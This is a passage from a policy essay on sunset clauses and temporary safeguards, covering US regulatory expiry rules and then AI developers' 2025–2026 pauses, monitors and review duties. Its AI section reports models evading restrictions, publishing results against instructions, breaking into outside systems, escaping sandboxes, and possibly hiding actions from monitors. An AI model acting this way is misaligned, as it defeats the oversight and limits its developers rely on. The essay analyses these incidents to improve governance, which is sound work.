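3. The agency may then extend the rule as often as it likes, by up to five years at a time. If it does nothing, the rule ends.

Asking for comments on a rule or amending it doesn't postpone its end date. The order exempts "regulatory permitting regimes authorized by statute" and applies only as far as the law allows.

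The order lists every regulation that the offshore safety bureau has issued under the main offshore drilling law. On its face, that includes the deadlines for plugging idle wells in the Gulf of Mexico, unless they fall under the exception for permitting regimes. If the bureau let those deadlines expire, owners could leave the wells unplugged for longer.

The argument for the order is that agencies rarely re-examine their rules. According to the White House, federal regulations now fill almost 200,000 pages, and in such a volume "serious reexamination seldom occurs". An end date forces an agency to justify each rule or let it expire. *Zero Is the Magic Number for Cutting Red Tape*, an article from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group, cites Idaho, which removed tens of thousands of restrictions after starting a similar process in 2019. The figure doesn't show whether the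 state was right to remove them.

The record is clearest for three of the agencies, none of which met the 30 September 2025 deadline. The order sets no penalty for missing it.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power and gas transmission, chose 53 regulations to expire on 5 December 2026 unless it extends them. It took one off the list after an objection. Crowell & Moring's *FERC Sunsets 53 Administrative Regulations* describes the regulations as administrative.

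The Department of Energy published a rule in May 2026 that would have put end dates in 21 parts of its regulations, including one that protects contractors' employees. One objector pointed out that the regulations would expire even if the department never held the promised comment period. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), but an identical proposal is still pending.

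### The NRC and the airliner rule

The NRC read the exceptions broadly. *The Sunset Rule* (NRC, 2025) excluded the vast majority of the agency's regulations, either because they protect public health and safety or because they belong to its licensing system. The NRC also set an end date for some rules that the order didn't cover but that it considered useless. One set governs gaseous diffusion plants, which enriched uranium by a now-obsolete method. The agency last certified such a plant in 1996. Another creates a fast-track hearing that nobody has ever used. These rules will end on 8 January 2027 unless the NRC extends them, and their loss seems unlikely to affect anyone.

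The list also included a 2009 rule that required applicants for new reactors to assess what would happen if a large commercial aircraft hit the plant, and to show that the core would stay cool or the containment would stay intact, according to Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026). The NRC took the rule off the list in January 2026 after receiving objections. But in April it gave the rule an end date of 8 April 2027 and answered the objectors in *The Sunset Rule* (2026).

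The NRC argued that it had never considered the rule necessary for adequate protection, and that airports and cockpits are now more secure. Another regulation also requires plans for dealing with large fires and explosions, including those caused by aircraft. The objectors replied that a plan for fighting a fire after a crash can't replace a stronger design. The NRC conceded that the two rules have "slightly different objectives".

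Its argument about cost is weaker than it looks. In 2009, applicants were planning large reactors with thick containment buildings, so the main expense was the assessment. Some new designs may not have one of these buildings and could cost much more to protect, but the rule would also change those designs the most. The NRC answers that these reactors are smaller and may release less radioactivity in an accident. That may be a good answer, but the agency has not yet done the analysis.

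The NRC promises a full analysis of costs and benefits, with public comment, before it removes the rule. But under the text it adopted, the rule "shall cease to have effect" on 8 April 2027 unless the NRC decides to extend it, even if the analysis is late. The agency could have avoided this with a clause that kept the rule in force until it had published the analysis and a decision.

A mistake would mainly harm future designs. Plants that have already done the assessment keep the results in their licensing documents, but their owners could later change the protective features through the ordinary procedure, which requires a safety evaluation.

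### The case for temporary laws

Jacob Gersen, an American law professor, argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that a legislature facing a newly recognised risk should usually prefer a temporary law. It can then act at once, watch what happens, and decide again when it knows more. A permanent law passed as quickly would lock in the legislature's first guesses, and the law's supporters would later defend them.

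The 2006 chemical law fits that description well. By 2023, the programme had run for 16 years, so Congress had the experience that Gersen's argument calls for, but the senators on the floor were arguing about a different bill. An end date can force a legislature to find time for a law, but it doesn't ensure that legislators read the evidence.

Sofia Ranchordás argues in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) that legal certainty doesn't require laws to be permanent, and that people can plan around an end date they know in advance. But they may not know whether the law will be renewed. In June 2023, a chemical company knew when the programme would expire, but not whether a new security system would still be compulsory in August.

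Lobbyists and legislators can also bargain each time a law comes up for renewal. Its opponents can ask for concessions, and so can anyone with an unrelated demand, as happened with the chemical programme. But time limits can also weaken the incentive to lobby, because an interest group should pay less for a favour that lasts two years than for a permanent one.

The most common outcome may be an extension that nobody thinks about. The EPA's power to charge fees under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US law on toxic chemicals, was due to expire in 2026. Both houses of Congress held hearings on reforming the law, but they postponed reform and extended the fees to 11 December in a general budget law, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

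There is little data on how often temporary measures are renewed. After the 2014 law, Congress renewed the chemical programme three times and failed to renew it the fourth time, but one programme is too few to estimate a general rate. The energy regulators' rules will provide a better count when the first of them reach their end dates in December and January. But a high renewal rate could mean either that most of the rules were worth keeping or that officials extended them without reviewing them.

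Short extensions are riskier than they look, even when the renewal rate is high, because each one adds another occasion on which a useful law can lapse by accident. Suppose a useful law has a 95 per cent chance of renewal each time. If it needs renewing every five years, it has about a 14 per cent chance of lapsing within 15 years. If it needs renewing every year, the chance is about 54 per cent.

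### Choosing what should expire

These cases suggest that drafters should put the end date on the permission to operate and a review date on the protection. The Tarn Lane clause did this by ending the filling of the tank, and Congress did it by ending interim status for hazardous-waste sites while keeping the duty to monitor groundwater. The rule matters because people miss deadlines, and the drafter can choose who bears the consequences when they do.

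| What the drafter writes | If nobody acts by the date | Who bears the cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| An end date on the permission | The operator stops | The operator, and people who depend on its output |
| An end date on the protection | The operator carries on with less protection | Workers and neighbours |
| A review date on the protection | The protection continues | The operator, which may be paying for something useless |

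The chemical programme strongly supports the rule. Almost everyone with a vote or a stake wanted the protection to continue, and it ended anyway. The airliner rule supports it less strongly, because the NRC may turn out to be right about the costs. The gaseous diffusion rules count against it. They stayed in the regulations for about 30 years after the last certification, which suggests that agencies don't remove old rules just because they can. But an unused rule imposes almost no burden, so this is weak evidence for letting protections expire.

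The drafting rule can give the wrong answer when a safety measure is expensive. Suppose a type of battery catches fire in a warehouse, and the regulator orders all 200 warehouses that stock it to keep a guard beside the batteries day and night. Each guard costs £10,000 a month. A year later, the maker has recalled and destroyed every battery of that type, so the guards are no longer needed. The order has a review date, but the regulator is short of staff and takes another 18 months to repeal it. In that time, the warehouses pay £36 million for unnecessary guards. They would have saved all of it if the order had expired after a year.

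A one-year end date would have been right only by luck, though. If the recall had taken 15 months, the guards would have left while some batteries were still there. A better order would tie the duty to the hazard, letting a warehouse dismiss its guard once an independent inspector confirms that the batteries are gone. The owner then has a reason to arrange the inspection and doesn't have to wait for the regulator to rewrite the order.

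Some rules have no such event to wait for. For example, nobody can certify that terrorists no longer want to attack chemical plants. For those rules, the drafter could let companies demand a decision on whether the rule is still needed, and ask a court to order one if the regulator doesn't answer within, say, six months. The rule would stay in force in the meantime. Companies would still pay for a useless rule for some months, so an end date on the protection is the better choice where the rule is very expensive and the danger slight.

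Sometimes drafters have to accept an end date because the legislature will pass only a temporary law. A temporary chemical security law that lasted nearly 17 years was much better than nothing. But Congress could have made its expiry less damaging by ending only CISA's power to impose new duties, and leaving existing security plans, inspections and watchlist checks in force until it voted to end them.

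## Temporary safeguards at AI developers in 2025 and 2026

The chemical security programme could continue only if Congress voted to extend it. But the companies that build the most capable AI models write most of their temporary safety measures themselves, so they can usually end or change one without outside approval.

A filter, access restriction, monitor or pause is a temporary safety measure if an AI developer adds it because a model is about to ship or has just misbehaved, and the developer is still looking for a better solution. This definition includes a monitor used while researchers retrain a badly behaved model, but excludes a filter that the developer always meant to keep.

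Pausing a model's training is much like shutting down a chemical plant, which is the alternative to running it under a temporary measure. In AI development, the temporary measure is often the monitoring or restricted access under which work resumes. A pause is also a protection, so a fixed end date could do harm, and the condition for restarting matters most.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter filters and security, which it calls ASL-3 protections. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional. It hadn't established that the model needed the protections, but it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests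 showed that the model fell short of that threshold. It later released other models, including Claude Opus 4.5, at the same level. The provisional measure stayed in place, but this did no obvious harm because the measure added protection rather than substituting for a missing safeguard.

### A model that works for days

Most of the measures introduced in 2026 followed misbehaviour by AI models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone on hard problems for very long periods. A small number of staff used it under monitoring. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it published results outside the company, although it had been instructed to report them only internally.

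OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity and restored limited access.

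The replay tested the safeguards against known failures, which makes it better evidence than a description of the safeguards would have been. But the set of failures was small, and OpenAI concedes that a model won't necessarily repeat the same action in a replay. The company had also seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since it restored access, but this is weak evidence, just as two months without an accident were at Flixborough.

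OpenAI gave no date for reviewing or replacing the arrangement. It says it has been adjusting the monitor to interrupt staff less often without weakening it. That may well be right, because the first version was deliberately cautious. The risk is that small changes gradually weaken the monitor, just as each form in the Tarn Lane renewals slightly reduced the operator's duty. A reviewer would need to compare today's monitor with the one that passed the replay, and OpenAI hasn't published enough for an outsider to do that.

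### OpenAI's pauses in August

During a test of hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

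On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI defines these levels in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

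OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence that its models behave as intended (alignment). Many other jobs would stay paused until staff had moved them to computers that met the new security standard.

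The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI had not announced this as a limit beforehand, so outsiders could not have held the company to it.

The largest run restarted on 28 August, ten days after the post. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that new safety and security requirements were in place by then. It also reports a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of doing its assigned task. With its usual safeguards off, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. This is evidence that Astra is better aligned, but the run was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI hadn't specified how much evidence it would need. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company met its August condition or restarted on different grounds.

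One part of the new system does have a strict time limit. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. As under the Tarn Lane clause, the activity should stop if the teams are undecided, but here they have to pause it themselves.

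### Anthropic's training environments

Developers train models in *environments*, artificial tasks with a rule for scoring the result. If a model can get a high score in one by cheating, training may teach it to cheat elsewhere. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

In April it froze all changes to its main models' training environments for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults, and each of these had to be repaired and recertified before it could be used in training again. But reviewers dismissed some of the automatic monitor's warnings as false alarms, so some faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

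On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests at another company. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its own higher-risk training environments. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the aim was to gain time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its *sandboxes*, the sealed-off computing spaces in which models run.

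By 31 August most of the training had resumed. Some environments stayed closed until a person could review them, and others until an improved monitor was ready. These are usable exit conditions because company staff can check whether the review or the upgrade has happened.

Anthropic was still investigating why its models had acted as they did. Like Nypro at Flixborough, it restarted before it knew the cause, but it had first added monitoring and isolation. In a later update, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe. By then it was testing for the behaviour directly and had renewed efforts to repair or remove the environments that encouraged it.

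### Limits on what Astra may do

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It planned to release the model soon but limit access to its most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Others who defend computer systems would get access later through an OpenAI programme called Daybreak Blue.

The company published no date for that expansion and no test that would trigger it. It also declined to give a specific time frame for the broad release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI expected the wider safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, sometimes stopping legitimate work, and planned to keep adjusting them.

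OpenAI had good reason to start strictly. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It failed to refuse about one in twelve, and although other filters should catch some of those, they can make mistakes too. A restriction of this kind can safely stay in place for years, so the lack of an end date isn't a serious fault. OpenAI's failure to state what evidence would justify relaxing the safeguards matters more, because customers will complain about blocked work.

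### The September pause and how it ended

On 20 September, an agent in training got past OpenAI's restrictions on internet access. The company stopped that training run and later decided to pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed the gap was closed and done more *red-teaming*, in which people or AI agents try to defeat the safeguards. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* also reports that OpenAI would not resume training the model involved.

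OpenAI did not estimate how long this would take, according to *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026), a report in the Brazilian magazine Exame. Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, told the magazine that the big question was whether the company would patch the problem and restart as fast as possible, or find the root cause.

Work resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI put the pause at 11 days, a figure counted from the day of the incident. The company announced the wider pause on 25 September, so that part lasted between six and 11 days.

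During the red-teaming, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. The company fixed these before restarting and also barred internet access. This partly answers von Arx, since OpenAI had looked well beyond the original gap. But OpenAI said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a harder route may exist.

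### Anthropic's delay over the winter

Anthropic announced another delay on 30 November. It moved the start of its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January at the earliest (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as a precaution and not a response to an incident, so it fits the definition of a temporary safety measure only loosely.

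Anthropic postponed training a new AI model until January at the earliest, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Smaller-scale research continued during the pause and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

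Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and it introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to develop later ones, so that staff have time to study it first. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days.

### Commercial pressure

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company wants in place as its models become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Later that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that competition makes safety harder, and warned that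 commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom".

Other developers have comparable clauses. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* made the company's adoption of its protocols depend partly on whether others adopted similar ones.

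The argument for such clauses is that a careful company that stops alone may not make anybody safer, because a careless rival would build the dangerous model anyway and the careful company would lose its influence over how the industry behaves. But only one developer at a time can have a significant lead over all the others, so if every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one would have to pause at any time. None would have to pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

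Safeguards also cost money. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and says that stricter security brought "great cost and delays" to its research. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, 11 days before it announced its delay. The market valued the company at $2 trillion on the first day and later at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. UNN attributes the gap between the 14-day wait and the recommended 60 to 90 days to pressure from investors and rivals. That is plausible, but the company might also have started with a short wait to learn how well the rule works, and Amodei has not ruled out a longer one.

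KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. This is the strongest evidence that commercial interests do not always prevail over safety. Anthropic's winter delay is also hard to explain by short-term profit. The company had new shareholders to please, its revised policy had made it easier to avoid pausing, and Amodei described the delays as costly.

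Amodei claims more broadly that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The blogger thezvi only partly agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act.

The last possibility makes the pauses hard to interpret. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm's computers also has commercial reasons to stop, because a second break-in could drive away customers and bring in regulators. OpenAI's pauses in August and September both followed such incidents, so they don't show what the company would do if pausing could only hurt its business. The pauses were short, but that doesn't prove the company rushed. OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out that Astra was Critical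 to concluding that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Whether that was long enough depends on how much testing the company did in that time, which the dates alone can't show.

The leaders of both companies now want outside rules. Anthropic supports a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing development across the industry, and Amodei argues that only legislation can make every developer comply. A company would have less need to ask for such rules if it expected its rivals to match its restraint.

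### End dates, exit conditions and outside checks

The table lists the terms the developers published. The terms for the September pause and the winter delay come from press accounts of the developers' statements.

| Date and trigger | Safeguard | Stated end condition | Decision-maker | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025: Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons | ASL-3 filters and security | Tests showing that the model falls short of the threshold | Anthropic | Later models released at the same level |
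| April 2026: faulty training environments | Freeze on changes | Faulty environments repaired and certified again | Anthropic | Freeze ended after about a month, but some faults got through |
| By July 2026: long-running model evaded restrictions | Limited access under a new monitor | None | OpenAI | In place on 20 July, with the monitor under adjustment |
| July 2026: break-in at Hugging Face | Pause in training models for release | None announced beforehand | OpenAI | Ended after two weeks |
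| July and August 2026: the break-in, and Astra's hacking ability | Hold on the largest training run | More evidence of alignment | OpenAI | Restarted on 28 August |
| July 2026: Claude models entered real systems | Pause of higher-risk training environments | Review by a person, or an improved monitor | Anthropic | Most training resumed by 31 August |
| September 2026: Astra rated Critical | Advanced hacking functions for testers only | Wider access later, with no date or test | OpenAI | Expansion planned |
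| September 2026: agent reached the internet | Pause of training, testing and tool use | Gap closed and more red-teaming done | OpenAI | Resumed on 1 October |
| November 2026: no incident | Pretraining delayed to January at the earliest | Anthropic satisfied with its progress on safety | Anthropic | Delay under way in early December |

None of these nine measures had a date by which the developer had to finish a permanent fix or stop. The only published date, in January, is the earliest that Anthropic may begin. Six measures had an exit condition. The most precise conditions required a particular repair, review or test, but "more evidence of alignment" and being "satisfied" let the company decide what is enough. The other three measures, all at OpenAI, had no date and no condition that anyone could apply. The list covers only what two companies chose to disclose, so it can't show how common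 such terms are across the industry.

In every case the developer also decided for itself when to restart or relax the measure. When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, it told the US government voluntarily, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The McDonnell Douglas cargo door campaign was also voluntary, but the regulator had drafted an order it could have issued instead.

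Outsiders can test some safeguards without the company's help. For example, anyone with access to Astra can send it a forbidden request and see whether it refuses. But outsiders can't check whether a training run has stopped, or whether a monitor inside the company is switched on, unless the company gives them access.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to allow outside reviews of their safety measures. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine its models and safety practices. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, carried out a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since repaired every weakness affecting safeguards in use. The reviewers had not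 verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

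## Setting time limits and reviews for AI safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic set no deadlines for replacing their temporary safeguards. AI developers have some duties to review their safety measures under state laws, a European code and their own promises, but almost all of these duties concern a developer's whole safety policy. A temporary filter or monitor could therefore stay in place through several reviews without anybody deciding whether to replace it.

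### The review duties that exist

The most detailed duties are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text.

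Each company writes a *framework* describing how it assesses and reduces severe risks. It must assess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or that staff aren't following it. Such grounds can include a serious incident or a safeguard becoming less effective. If the company finds that it may break its framework in future, it must plan how to put this right, but the code sets no deadline for finishing the work.

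The code's rules on *model reports* come closer to requiring a review of a single safeguard. When a company releases a model, it gives the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and listing the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If the explanation depends on a monitor that catches 95 per cent of misuse attempts, and a later test shows that it now catches 80 per cent, the company has to update the report within a reasonable time, without waiting for the yearly assessment. If the risks are no longer acceptable, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and assess the risks again. No other duty described here has such a strong consequence, but the company defines acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets that definition.

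Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. An older model can drop out of this schedule when a more capable one replaces it, even if a million people still use it behind the same temporary filter. After that, the company has to update the report only if something undermines it.

California's SB 53 has less to do with individual safeguards. Under the law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law sets no standard for passing the yearly review, but a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil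 penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law defines a large developer as one with revenue above $500 million a year, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest of them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Act contains the same yearly review, but a developer needs the regulator's agreement to change the three-month schedule, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to renew a disclosure statement every two years, and bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current one.

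This limit applies to a registration, not to a safeguard. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer could renew it on time while relying on a temporary safeguard that is years old. But the regulator can decide what else the statement must contain, and might be able to require a list of temporary safeguards.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law and their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 315 also has rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. Such an audit should catch a developer that promised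 a monitor and then switched it off, but probably not one that promised a monitor "until a better solution is available" and then stopped looking for one.

Companies have also made their own promises. Under a policy adopted in February 2026, Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, covering its models and safeguards together. At the same time, it dropped its pledge to pause, so the company would decide how to respond to a worrying report, and no stop would be automatic. In September 2026, six technology companies including Anthropic and OpenAI signed an accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These arrangements are also company-wide, and because the accord is voluntary, a company that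 failed an audit would break its promise without breaking the law.

### Reassessing a safeguard after release

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gives advice about the safeguards themselves. Its *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) deals with measures that stop people from using a model to cause harm, such as filters and account bans. The institute recommends five steps:

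1. State what the safeguards have to achieve.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work.
4. Plan how to reassess them after release.
5. Justify why the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The fourth step matters most for a temporary measure, because a filter can fail even if the company changes nothing. If somebody publishes a new *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards, a filter that blocked 99 attempts in 100 on Monday may block only 60 on Tuesday. A useful plan specifies when the developer will test again and which results would make the safeguard inadequate. It is best to settle this before release, when no customers would lose access if the safeguard fell short. The principles are only advice, though, so a developer can skip a reassessment and keep its model on sale.

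Some researchers have proposed approvals that would lapse or need regular renewal. They start from the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) treat a deployment decision as covering a particular AI system, setting and period. They recommend that institutions monitor safety cases continuously and revoke approval quickly if necessary. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024) propose software that would link each claim in the argument to measurements of the system, so that the developer learns when a claim no longer holds.

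Live measurements and end dates work best together. Suppose a developer claims that its monitor reads every session, but a software fault causes it to miss a tenth of them. A live measurement would reveal this within hours, whereas an end date might be months away. But the measurement only produces a warning, which a busy company can ignore, while an end date forces somebody to act. However, an approval can expire only if somebody had to give it, and none of the state laws requires a regulator to approve a model before release.

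### What carries over from industry

Most of the terms in the Tarn Lane clause have an equivalent for an AI safeguard.

| Term | At Tarn Lane | For an AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The maintenance manager, with a safety engineer checking | An executive in charge of the fix, with somebody outside research and product checking |
| Exit condition | The new trip closes the valve in a test | A test result that the developer specified beforehand |
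| Default on expiry | No solvent enters the tank | The risky function switches off |
| Renewal cap | One renewal, with a final date | The same, counted from the day the gap appeared |
| Register | Every temporary measure on the site | Every temporary safeguard, including those on older models |

The EU code already divides the first job this way. The executives who run research or products also manage the risks from them, but another executive who runs neither must monitor how well they do it.

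The formula that turns a risk limit into a date can't be used for AI safeguards, because nobody has the failure records needed to estimate how often a monitored AI agent will cause a disaster. A developer can, however, measure how often a safeguard misses and how much people use the model. Suppose customers run 200,000 sessions a month, the agent attempts something forbidden in one session in 10,000, and the monitor misses one attempt in 20. The monitor will then miss one attempt a month. If use triples, it will miss three a month, even though it is as accurate as before. A limit on the number of sessions would account for the increased use, just as the FAA counted flights when it ordered checks on old 747 repairs. It would not account for how much harm a missed attempt might do.

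AI models also have much shorter lives than tanks. A developer may replace a model within months, and the new model may or may not have the same problem. If the company recorded the temporary monitor only for the old model, it could release the new one without a monitor, even though nobody had decided to remove it. The time limit should therefore be tied to the problem and carry over from one model to the next, just as the Tarn Lane limit was tied to the missing trip.

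Deadlines are hardest to set when nobody knows what the permanent fix will be. Tarn Lane could order a new trip, but a developer can't order a method for making a model reliably obey its instructions. If the deadline simply required a fix, the developer would have to either stop or exaggerate its progress. A fairer deadline would require the developer to have a fix that passes the test, show through its full approval procedure that the temporary measure is good enough to keep permanently, or switch the function off.

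The last difference is that AI developers mostly make these decisions themselves, so a deadline has little force unless outsiders can see it and learn when the developer changes it.

### How often to review

The speed of AI progress gives a rough idea of how soon a review becomes out of date. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Two later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using METR's stricter measure of 80 per cent success, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gave "roughly every four months".

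Between two reviews, the length grows by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the interval divided by the doubling time. If the doubling time is four months, the length doubles three times in a year, so it grows by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

| Time between reviews | Growth if length doubles every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 17 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |
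| Six months | 4.1 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Three months | 2.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |

Suppose a developer tests a monitor on a model that can complete two-hour tasks. At the four-month rate, its best model a year later can complete 16-hour tasks. With quarterly reviews, its best model at the next test can complete tasks of only about three hours and 20 minutes. Short intervals also make it less important to know the true rate, because the three estimates differ by a factor of five over a year but only by about one and a half over three months.

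On these figures, a yearly review seems too slow for a safeguard that the developer improvised for its current model, but it may be adequate for a framework, which deals mostly with procedures. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code suggested updating it about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. Task length would grow 64-fold in two years at the same rate.

Task length is only a rough guide to risk. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear scores, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current set. A model that can work eight times as long might be no more dangerous if the safeguard blocks a particular chemical recipe, or far more dangerous if the extra hours are enough to find a way out of a sandbox. The long-running OpenAI model that kept looking for ways around its restrictions suggests that the second case can happen.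 A filter can also fail when the model hasn't changed, because attackers have learned something new.

### Dates and triggers

The smooth growth in the table is an average over many models. A particular model usually improves in jumps, when its developer retrains it or gives it new tools. If a company reviews its monitor on 1 April and releases a more capable model on 2 April, a quarterly schedule lets the new model run for almost three months with a monitor that hasn't been tested on it. A *trigger*, an event that requires a review whatever the date, avoids this. Under the EU code, if a company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires a new model report, it must finish the report and the risk assessment it is based on before releasing the change.

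Triggers work only if somebody notices the event and admits that it counts. Phrases in the code such as "reasonable grounds" and "materially undermined" are open to interpretation, and a company in a hurry can describe a new version as a minor update. Triggers also miss gradual changes, such as a series of small adjustments to a monitor. A scheduled comparison with an earlier version can catch these.

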